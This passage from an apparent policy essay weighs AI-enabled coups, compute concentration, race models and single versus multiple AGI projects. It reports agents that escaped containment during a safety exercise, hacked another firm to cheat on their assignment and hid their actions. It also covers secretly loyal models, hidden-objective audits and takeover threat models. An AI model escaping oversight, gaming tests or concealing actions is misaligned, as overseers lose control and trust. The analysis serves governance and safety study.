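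Governments could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. That is a serious difficulty, but hardly a reason to oppose the payments, since people with neither wages nor payments would have even less power.

All this might not happen gradually. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose their influence. Millions of people who lost their jobs would presumably vote, strike or riot well before they had lost all influence, and a government might respond by restricting AI or by using it to suppress them. Gradual change could therefore provoke a crisis in which somebody attempts a coup, so the slow route could lead to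 the fast one.

### Would a kind ruler make it acceptable?

It would be wrong for anyone to gain all this power, even if they used it well, curing diseases and leaving people mostly alone. There are several old arguments for this in political philosophy.

The most direct concern is domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, that is, without having to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes every day, but only as long as the master allows it, so he has reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit considers the slave unfree because the master could interfere, whether or not he ever does.

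This idea of domination fits AI well because it doesn't require a prediction about how the powerful will behave. A company that could cut anyone off from the tools they need to earn a living would dominate its users even if it never cut anyone off. Elizabeth Anderson makes a related argument about employers in *Private Government* (2017), where she describes firms as governments whose subjects have almost no say in how the firms are run. Workers can at least quit and look for another employer. If one group controlled the AI that every employer used, quitting would offer much less protection.

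The argument from consent goes back at least to John Locke, whose *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can rightly rule them without their agreement. Nobody has agreed to live under the owner of an AI system, but hardly anyone has agreed to live under their present government either. David Hume made this objection in 1748, comparing a poor peasant's supposed consent to that of a man carried onto a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. The argument from consent is therefore weaker than the argument from domination. A more convincing version claims only that people should be able to remove their rulers. A ruler whose power no longer depended on anybody's help would be very hard to remove.

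Another argument against concentrated power is that people benefit from having a variety of ways to live. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), wanted people to try different ways of living, because nobody knows in advance which are good and because what suits one person can be miserable for another. Isaiah Berlin argued in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) that genuine values such as liberty and equality conflict, so no single arrangement can achieve them all. Even a kind ruler would have to choose among them for everyone. If the ruler chose badly, there might be no other society left to learn from, and AI advisers that were too agreeable might not point out the mistake.

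Some philosophers don't accept that concentrated power is wrong in itself. Richard Arneson thinks that a form of government should be judged by its results, and that democracy is justified only if it produces better ones. On that view, a wise and kind ruler would be acceptable, but we still have to ask how likely such a ruler is. The people who try to seize power, and those who would win a struggle for it, are not a random sample of humanity. Even a kind ruler can grow old, go mad or be succeeded by someone worse. Arneson's standard and Pettit's therefore lead to much the same policy in practice.

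### How concentrated AI is today

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* defines it as the sum of the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

Here s₁ through sₙ are the percentage market shares of the n firms. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with 100 equal firms scores 100. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American regulators generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

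Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research and for training and running their models. The estimates are given as equivalent numbers of H100 chips.

| Developer | Computing power used | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
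| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

The HHI of about 2,200 mainly shows that the five firms are fairly equal in size, since 4.5 equal firms would produce the same score (10,000 divided by the index). A score that high counts as highly concentrated, but mostly because only five firms are included, and any five would score at least 2,000 even if they were all the same size. Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain, and Google DeepMind could have been using between about 1 million and 2.5 million.

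The answer depends heavily on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to other purposes, such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements. The five developers used roughly 30% of the world's total. If the market included every user of AI chips, those five would contribute only about 200 points.

Chip ownership is different again, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 25%. Google's share adds 625 points to the concentration index, and the other four would add about 530 if they divided their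 46% equally. Because those four differ in size and there are many small owners, the index is probably around 1,200 or 1,300, which is moderately concentrated.

AI computing power is far more concentrated among countries than among companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of nearly 5,300.

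The relevant figure depends on who might abuse the power. The number of developers, which is somewhat reassuring, is the one to use if the threat comes from inside a company. If the threat is a head of government who could give orders to every company in the country, the number of countries matters more, and it is much less reassuring.

The index also treats the developers as independent, but they aren't entirely. Anthropic rents chips from Google, its competitor, and both have rented some from SpaceX. The index doesn't measure how power is divided inside a firm, where one executive may make the decisions. It may be most useful for judging changes in concentration. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. A merger of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would add about 1,470 points, and regulators already treat an increase of more than 100 as significant. A single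 project that absorbed all five developers would score 10,000.

Test scores measure a model's abilities more directly than the computing power used to build it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 when it came out on November 9, 2026, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead represents a little over four months of progress. But on November 17, only eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied the record.

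### Would rivals and copies prevent it?

These figures support the most common objection to this worry, that nobody is far enough ahead to take over. If one developer's AI helped its owner attempt a coup, several other developers would have AI almost as good that they could use to resist. The gap would have to grow enormously before a takeover could work.

A small lead in AI might become a large one if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is four months ahead, and its latest model makes its research three times as fast. Its rival needs four months to build an equally good model, and in that time the leader makes what used to be a year's progress. The rival then speeds up too. It is still four months behind, but the gap in ability is now three times as large. A short lead is therefore less reassuring when progress is fast. Public test scores also leave out unreleased models, where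 a dangerous lead would first appear.

Having rivals doesn't protect against every kind of coup, either. A head of government with a loyal AI workforce only needs systems that are better than the people who might resist, even if rivals have better ones. A secretly loyal model could help carry out a coup without being the best available, if the army had bought it. Rivals also have to notice what is happening and be willing to act, and in a political crisis some might prefer to stay on good terms with the likely winner.

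Another objection is that AI spreads too quickly for anyone to monopolize it, since open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading models. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but users hadn't yet received. Anyone can now use abilities that would once have required expert knowledge or privileged access.

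Releasing advanced models for anyone to download makes exclusive access harder to keep, but it doesn't clearly make coups harder. A small group that wanted to cause chaos would need fewer skilled people if it could use such a model. And a downloaded model is little protection against a government with its own data centers and police.

### Is AI itself the greater danger?

An attempted coup could also help misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers didn't intend. One comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily have other people watch those systems at the same time. A system with its own goals could then keep the power it had taken. On this view, human coups and AI takeovers are partly the same danger, and preventing coups also reduces the risk of a takeover. People who mostly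 fear losing control of AI would therefore have a reason to prevent coups, though they may see concentrated power as a distraction and would rather have fewer developers than more.

Success in alignment, the work of making AI do what its designers intend, would make AI less likely to take over by itself, but it would also give a would-be dictator more dependable AI. The case for worrying about people using AI to seize power therefore gets stronger as alignment improves. Neither danger is certain enough to justify ignoring the other, so it makes sense to begin with measures that reduce both.

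### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend several such measures, aimed at AI companies and governments.

In an audit for secret loyalties, independent experts would test a model before anyone uses it for important work. Such audits would help against both dangers, because a hidden loyalty to a person and a hidden goal of the AI's own would look much alike to an investigator. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. This suggests that an audit limited to asking the model questions is of little use. The experiment involved a single model whose makers weren't trying especially hard to beat the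 auditors, so a real plot might escape even a well-equipped team.

Auditors would also have to check how the company trained the model, and keep checking as the model changed. The people most able to insert a loyalty into the model are senior staff, who could also limit an audit. This is a strong reason to give auditors legal rights of access and have them report to someone outside the company.

Wider sharing of capabilities is meant to prevent exclusive access, and it doesn't have to mean releasing weights to everybody. A company could give its strongest systems to courts, legislators, opposition parties, independent researchers and rival firms when it gives them to the executive branch. If a government has AI that can find weaknesses in its opponents' arguments, laws and computers, its opponents should have AI that can find and repair them first. Dangerous abilities, such as those useful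 for biological weapons, could stay restricted. Choosing the recipients is difficult because an incumbent government would probably not pick its most effective critics, and a company might not want to annoy the government by choosing them.

Rules for official use would address the danger of AI workforces loyal to one person. Government systems should obey the law and the office, not the individual who holds it, and should refuse orders that a soldier or civil servant would have a duty to refuse. No official should be able to change those instructions alone. Courts and legislators should be able to see records of how the systems were used. A leader who controls the parliament could repeal these rules, as leaders have repealed other limits on their power. But repeal takes time and attracts attention, which gives people a chance to resist while the government still needs some of them.

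A government should also buy AI for critical work from several suppliers. Suppose each of four suppliers has a 5% chance of having sold it a secretly loyal system. If it buys everything from one of them, there is a 5% chance that every system is compromised. If it divides the work equally among all four, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 19%, but the chance that three or more are falls to about 0.05%. Dividing the work is a good trade as long as no single supplier's share is enough to seize power, so the government should be careful about who supplies the systems that command weapons or control communications.

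The calculation also assumes that the suppliers are independent. Four companies that rent computers from the same owner, or build their products on the same open-weight model, could share a hidden flaw. A government that wants real protection would have to check who made each supplier's underlying model and who owns the computers it uses.

All of these safeguards would be easier to adopt soon, while several companies and countries are close together in AI development. None can be sure of gaining a decisive lead, so each has some reason to accept limits that would also bind its rivals. A company or country that was clearly ahead would have much less reason to accept them.

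## One AGI project, several, or none

Competition gives AI developers a reason to accept limits that bind their rivals too, but it also gives them a reason to hurry. If five companies merged into one project, they would no longer have to skip safety tests to beat each other. But nobody outside the project would have similar AI and be able to expose its mistakes or resist its owners. This trade-off exists whether universities, governments or companies control AGI research.

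### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the racing side of the trade-off mathematically. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

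A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows either team's skill. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.9, it wins about 59.5% of the time, and its AI works in 90% of those cases, for a payoff of about 0.54. Because cutting safety raises a team's payoff, the other team does it too, and they continue until both reach a safety level of 0.5, where each can expect 0.25. If one team then went down to 0.4, it would win more often, but its payoff would fall to 0.24. So they stop at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster and half the payoff they would have had by staying safe.

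The general rule comes from the same reasoning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also costs it ε in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the cost are equal when s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. They give these risks:

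| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (µ) | No skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. So does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more and cutting corners helps less. More teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

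When no team's skill is known, the number of teams and their enmity affect the risk only through their product. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1, so merging four teams into two does not reduce the risk if their enmity doubles.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is lowest when teams don't know their own skill. This is a weak argument against making AI companies disclose what their systems can do. Such ignorance was a fair description of the field in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be, but companies now test their models constantly. For teams that already know their own skill, learning everyone else's raises the risk from 33% to 42% in one row of their table and lowers it from 56% to 42% in another.

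### What the model leaves out

A lone team in this model has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution, and the model assumes that a fully careful team can't fail. The risk is therefore zero, and these assumptions almost guarantee that the model favors a monopoly. It also leaves out the possibility that the winner's AI works perfectly and the winner uses it to rule everyone else.

All the teams dislike each other equally, too, which is a poor description of a world where American companies compete with each other and with China. Armstrong and colleagues suggest letting enmity vary, making information uncertain, and having the race unfold over time. A LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, adds that safety can help a team's performance, because an AI has to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. If that is right, part of the conflict between caution and speed disappears.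 (The part that remains is the dangerous part, since an AI can be reliable enough to sell and still have goals nobody intended.)

A later model changes the result by letting the race run for many rounds and adding a chance that careless teams suffer setbacks or punishment. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts found that teams ignoring safety tend to win when the prize is close, so regulation can help. When the prize is far away, society does better under some conditions if teams take more risks, and strict rules for everyone would then do harm. The case for slowing a race therefore depends on how close the prize is, and it is stronger in 2026 than when the model came out.

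### Would one Western project be better?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, revised March 2025) compares a single project with the several that exist now and considers both sides of the trade-off. It is by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-enabled coups*.

A merger would clearly reduce racing inside the West, though perhaps not by much. Teams within one project can still compete with each other, and a government could instead restrain separate companies by regulating them. Competition between companies also does some good. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and try to win customers with safer products. This last incentive seems weak in AI, because few customers can tell which products are safer.

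The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Hadshar and Davidson point out that building AI faster could reduce racing, because a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Pooling computers would help build that lead. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 the five leading American developers together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI, the largest of them. The cost of the biggest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, so pooling everything would give a one-time gain equal to about 17 months of growth.

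But China might respond by merging its own projects, and could try harder to steal the American model or to disrupt the supply of chips by blockading Taiwan. One big project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing later would be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead. In the racing model's terms, there would be fewer teams but more enmity between them.

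Hadshar and Davidson accept that they would be wrong about this if China lacked the computing power to keep up. China has received far less AI computing power than the United States, which supports the objection. But the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so the large US advantage in chips hasn't yet produced a long lead.

Theft matters because whoever steals a model's weights gets the model without having to develop it. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. Suppose each of five companies has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Even if a single project were a far more attractive target, with three times each company's risk, its chance of losing its weights would be lower, at 30%.

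That calculation makes the single project look slightly better than it is, because a thief would get a better model from it. Hadshar and Davidson also note that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. They think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have more reason to make one.

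Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would hold more resources than any one company does now, and fewer outside experts would be able to catch it misbehaving. With no competitor pushing it to sell its best systems, everyone else would probably get weaker AI, later and at a higher price. It would also have closer ties to the government, since a president can work closely with one project more easily than with five. All of this would make an AI-enabled coup easier. Lawmakers could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but a powerful enough project may be able to ignore them without the kind of penalty that companies face when they ignore competitors and lose customers.

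Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They call their work a rough research note and say that anyone very confident that centralizing would be good "shouldn't be". They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. That seems right, since five companies under no rules could easily be worse than one project under strict rules.

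Hadshar and Davidson doubt the argument that there is no real choice because training costs will eventually force everyone into one project. Those costs do push toward fewer projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also normally discourages monopolies.

### If AI takeover is the bigger danger

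People who expect AI to escape control can accept nearly all of this analysis and still reach the opposite conclusion. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledge is lower than many people's estimates.

Suppose a single AGI project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 6%. If the chance of takeover starts at 10%, the project reduces it by two percentage points, which is less than the three points it adds to the chance of dictatorship. If the chance of takeover starts at 50%, the project reduces it by ten points. If both outcomes are equally bad, the project reduces the overall risk only when the chance of takeover starts above 15%. That threshold would be lower for someone who considers extinction much worse than dictatorship because people can at least hope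 to overthrow a dictator's heirs.

Some people inside the companies think the risk of existential catastrophe is high. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thinks such a catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

An incident in 2026 gave such people more to worry about. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The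 episode is evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems for days, although the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not seize power.

Even if takeover risk is high, a merger is justified only if it would reduce that risk by a useful amount. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would, since they expect it to intensify the race with China. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, going from five projects to one might delay the catastrophe, but only stopping development would prevent it.

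### One training project, many sellers

Hadshar and Davidson also sketch a compromise. A single project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It would have to give many private companies access to models nearly as good as its best, and those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them.

This divides the six powers sensibly. Nobody would race to train the biggest model, because only one organization could do it. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and the sales income would go to firms that didn't control the training. If the project also couldn't lobby, buy media companies or use its models for its own purposes, it would be something like a waterworks, which is important to everybody but has little influence over how people use the water.

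Every supplier would depend on the same base model, so a secret loyalty inserted during pre-training could end up in all their products. Outside audits would matter more than they do now, because there would be no independently trained model to compare it with.

The boundary between training and adapting has also become harder to draw since 2024. Developers now use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. For Grok 4, xAI used roughly as much computing power on this stage as on pre-training. If private companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning, the race might move to that stage. Limiting them would give the central project control over most of what makes a model capable.

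A looser rule, which Hadshar and Davidson also mention, would leave several projects running and stop any of them from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. If spending keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and each dollar buys four times as much effective computing power each year, a tenfold difference is about one year of progress. The rule would do almost nothing today, when rivals are months apart, so adopting it now would be a fairly small burden. It would begin to matter if AI research by AI let one company pull away. It would also put weights in more places from which someone could steal them.

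### Building no AGI for now

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) rejects both a single AGI project and several. He runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He defines AGI as a system whose autonomy, generality and intelligence all match or exceed those of the most capable people. Systems with only one or two of these properties can be excellent tools, but one with all three can replace a person entirely, and Aguirre thinks people could not control much stronger versions of it.

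Companies are racing to build AGI for a share of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output, and countries are racing for military advantage. Each believes it would be the best steward of the resulting power. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it to its owner. If so, it hardly matters who owns it. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on that prediction, since Aguirre also worries about owners who do keep control.

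The plan has four parts:

1. Governments would require developers to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run models.
2. They would set hard limits on both, partly through security features in the chips themselves.
3. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that they would pay even if nobody could show carelessness. Makers of more limited tools would have some protection from this.
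4. The most capable systems would need strong guarantees of safety before anyone developed or released them.

Aguirre thinks the ban could be enforced because only a few companies make the specialized chips. It would eventually need international agreements, which he compares to those on nuclear weapons. The ban needn't be permanent, since humanity could decide to build something more powerful once it knew how to do so safely.

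A fixed limit on computing power would get weaker every year. If better methods keep reducing the computing needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, then a limit of 10²⁵ operations would, after four years, allow a model as capable as one that takes about 6 × 10²⁶ today, which is more than Grok 4 used. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected ordinary research. (Methods would probably improve more slowly under a ban, because developers discover many of them in large experiments.)

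Tools are also easy to turn into agents. Someone who has a general and intelligent model can add software that lets it pursue a goal by itself, so a "no autonomy" rule has to cover what users do as well as what companies build. It is also far from certain that tools would provide the benefits people hope for from AGI, though Aguirre believes they would. A patient with an incurable disease might reasonably want more than Aguirre's assurance, but also has a stake in AI not going badly wrong.

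### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought this position to the US Congress on September 23, 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability in most domains, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass.

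The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

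The pause would barely affect universities. A university with 500 good chips would need about 19 months of continuous training to reach the compute threshold. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that much compute.

Another part of the bill goes much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call also lists the capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Since AGI would by definition be able to do AI research, this clause would ban AGI as well as superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have, because the sponsors themselves say today's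 models can automate research.

That reading seems correct, and some supporters might welcome it. But a ban on possession could also cover people who have downloaded an open-weight model, and perhaps academics who train small models to deceive so they can learn to detect deception. Casar has since talked about a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs better AI, which Reason says he would make a priority in the next Congress. Such a law would affect fewer people it wasn't aimed at, though someone would still have to define the process it bans.

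Enforcement would take a great deal of power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, would have the new agency monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. To do this, officials would need to know where the large clusters of chips are, what is running on them, and what the models can do. They would also need access to model weights and the right to turn computers off.

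None of these powers would reach a data center in China. The bill would make international agreements and export controls official policy, and Roll Call reports that some in the industry oppose a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement. President Trump has dismissed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A government that believes this is close to the model's maximum enmity and would see a one-sided pause as losing. Representative Ro Khanna has proposed that the United States and China start by agreeing on basic inspections and safety standards, which each side could accept without much trust in the other.

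At home, the agency could stop a project without owning one, which is an advantage over a single national project. But it would still decide who gets a charter. The president can normally fire the head of a cabinet department, and the bill's board of independent experts would only give advice. A president who wanted one loyal developer could have the agency approve that developer's plans and reject everyone else's, which would create a single AGI project even though the law is meant to prevent any.

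## Government control and public ownership

A president who can decide which company gets a charter has a good deal of control over AGI without owning any of it. Governments could also take a much larger role. People who call for "public control" of AI may want the state to run the research itself, to command private laboratories through laws and contracts, to own shares in the companies, or only to tax what they earn. Nationalization properly means state ownership or direct command, but critics often use the word for milder plans too. The plans would divide the six powers over AI very differently:

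| Power | State runs the research | State commands companies | State owns half the shares | State taxes the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | State | Mostly company | Company, but the state can block | Company |
| Owning the computers | State | Company, unless the state redirects them | Company | Company |
| Holding the weights | State | Company, perhaps with a copy for the state | Company | Company |
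| Deciding what to publish | State | Company, except for state secrets | Company, but the state can block | Company |
| Deciding who may use it, and for what | State | State, for its own uses | Company, but the state can block | Company |
| Receiving the income | State | Company | Half each | Shared, at the tax rate |

A government can combine these roles. If it owned half of a company, bought its products and wrote its safety rules, it would have much more control than any one role would give it.

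### The atomic energy monopoly

The United States has already tried a state monopoly on a whole field of research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly every plant that could produce it. The act also barred patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for weapons.

The act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered almost everything about designing atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or generating power from that fuel. This information was secret unless the commission released it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because it was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even a professor who had never worked for the government. Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

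Universities and companies did much of the work in the US nuclear weapons program. The University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford. But the government chose the goals, owned the results and decided what the scientists could publish. Whether a university controlled the AGI research it hosted would likewise depend on the terms of its contract.

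Secrecy protected some of what Kantrowitz called "cherished errors". Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to withhold documents about human experiments that might cause a bad public reaction or lead to lawsuits. Most Americans learned the details only in the 1990s.

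The monopoly also gave officials an easy way to get rid of a critic. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war, chaired a committee that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission took away his security clearance, citing his character and associations. In an open field, a scientist who loses an argument with the government can continue the research elsewhere. Oppenheimer lost access to the subject. (The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.)

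The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, with help from wartime spies. Britain had worked on the American bomb but lost access to American data under the 1946 act. It tested its own bomb in 1952. By then the rules were also slowing civilian use of atomic energy, because electricity companies couldn't own a reactor or read much of the research. In June 1954 a Soviet reactor began supplying electricity to the public grid, and Britain was building a larger one.

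Congress revised the act that August. Private firms could now build and own reactors under license, patent civilian inventions, and apply to see restricted data. Companies were still reluctant to build reactors until 1957, when Congress limited their liability for accidents. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and has never given up control of nuclear weapons.

The revised act made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. Critics complained for years that the commission neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress split it up, creating a separate regulator. A government that owned an AGI project would have the same conflict between promotion and safety, with more money at stake.

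In 1946 the U.S. government already owned the atomic plants because it had paid for them during the war. But in 2026 private shareholders own the leading AI companies, and the Constitution would require the government to pay them if it took the companies over. Atomic material is also easier to count and guard than a file of model weights, though large data centers are about as hard to hide as a plutonium plant.

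### Safeguards for a government AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should run such a project, but proposes seven ways to make one less dangerous:

1. Technical staff would report dangerous abilities to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. A panel would hear dissenting staff, who could stay anonymous.
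2. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
3. A board of civilian technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to refuse new training runs or wider use of a model.
4. Auditors would check how well the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate how large the risk was.
5. A geopolitics division would track rival countries and plan for crises.
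6. A separate project would develop ways to verify international agreements.
7. A plan for automated research would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how much they could speed up the work.

The board would be the strongest of these safeguards. The technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to proceed before each major stage, such as starting training or giving a finished model access to new systems. A supermajority of the board would then have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone yet knows how to produce such evidence for models much more capable than today's. The project would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and its leaders would have to accept this from the start.

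The geopolitics division would stay separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress drove much of the haste in the Manhattan Project. Automated research would be limited partly because, if AI made the work thirty times as fast, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it.

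These safeguards mostly address the risk of AI that nobody controls. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentrated power largely out of the paper's scope, and would confine the board to technical safety so that it didn't become too powerful itself. But a model can pass every safety test and still do what a would-be dictator asks. Hastings-Woodhouse does want the geopolitics division to plan for a coup by people inside the project, and suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention in response. That could work against a rogue laboratory director, but it wouldn't help if the commander-in-chief attempted the coup.

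### Commanding companies without owning them

A government can also direct private laboratories without owning them. In the United States, the most powerful law for this is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, it lets the executive branch make companies accept contracts needed for national defense, and lets the president control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed.

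Read literally, those powers might let the president create a single national AGI project by reserving the available computing power for one government contractor. The companies would still belong to their shareholders, but only the contractor would have enough chips to train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

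The Supreme Court has ruled against a wartime president's seizure of private companies before. In April 1952, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger troops in Korea. Less than two months later, the Court ruled 6–3 that he couldn't do it without authority from Congress, and he returned the mills the same day.

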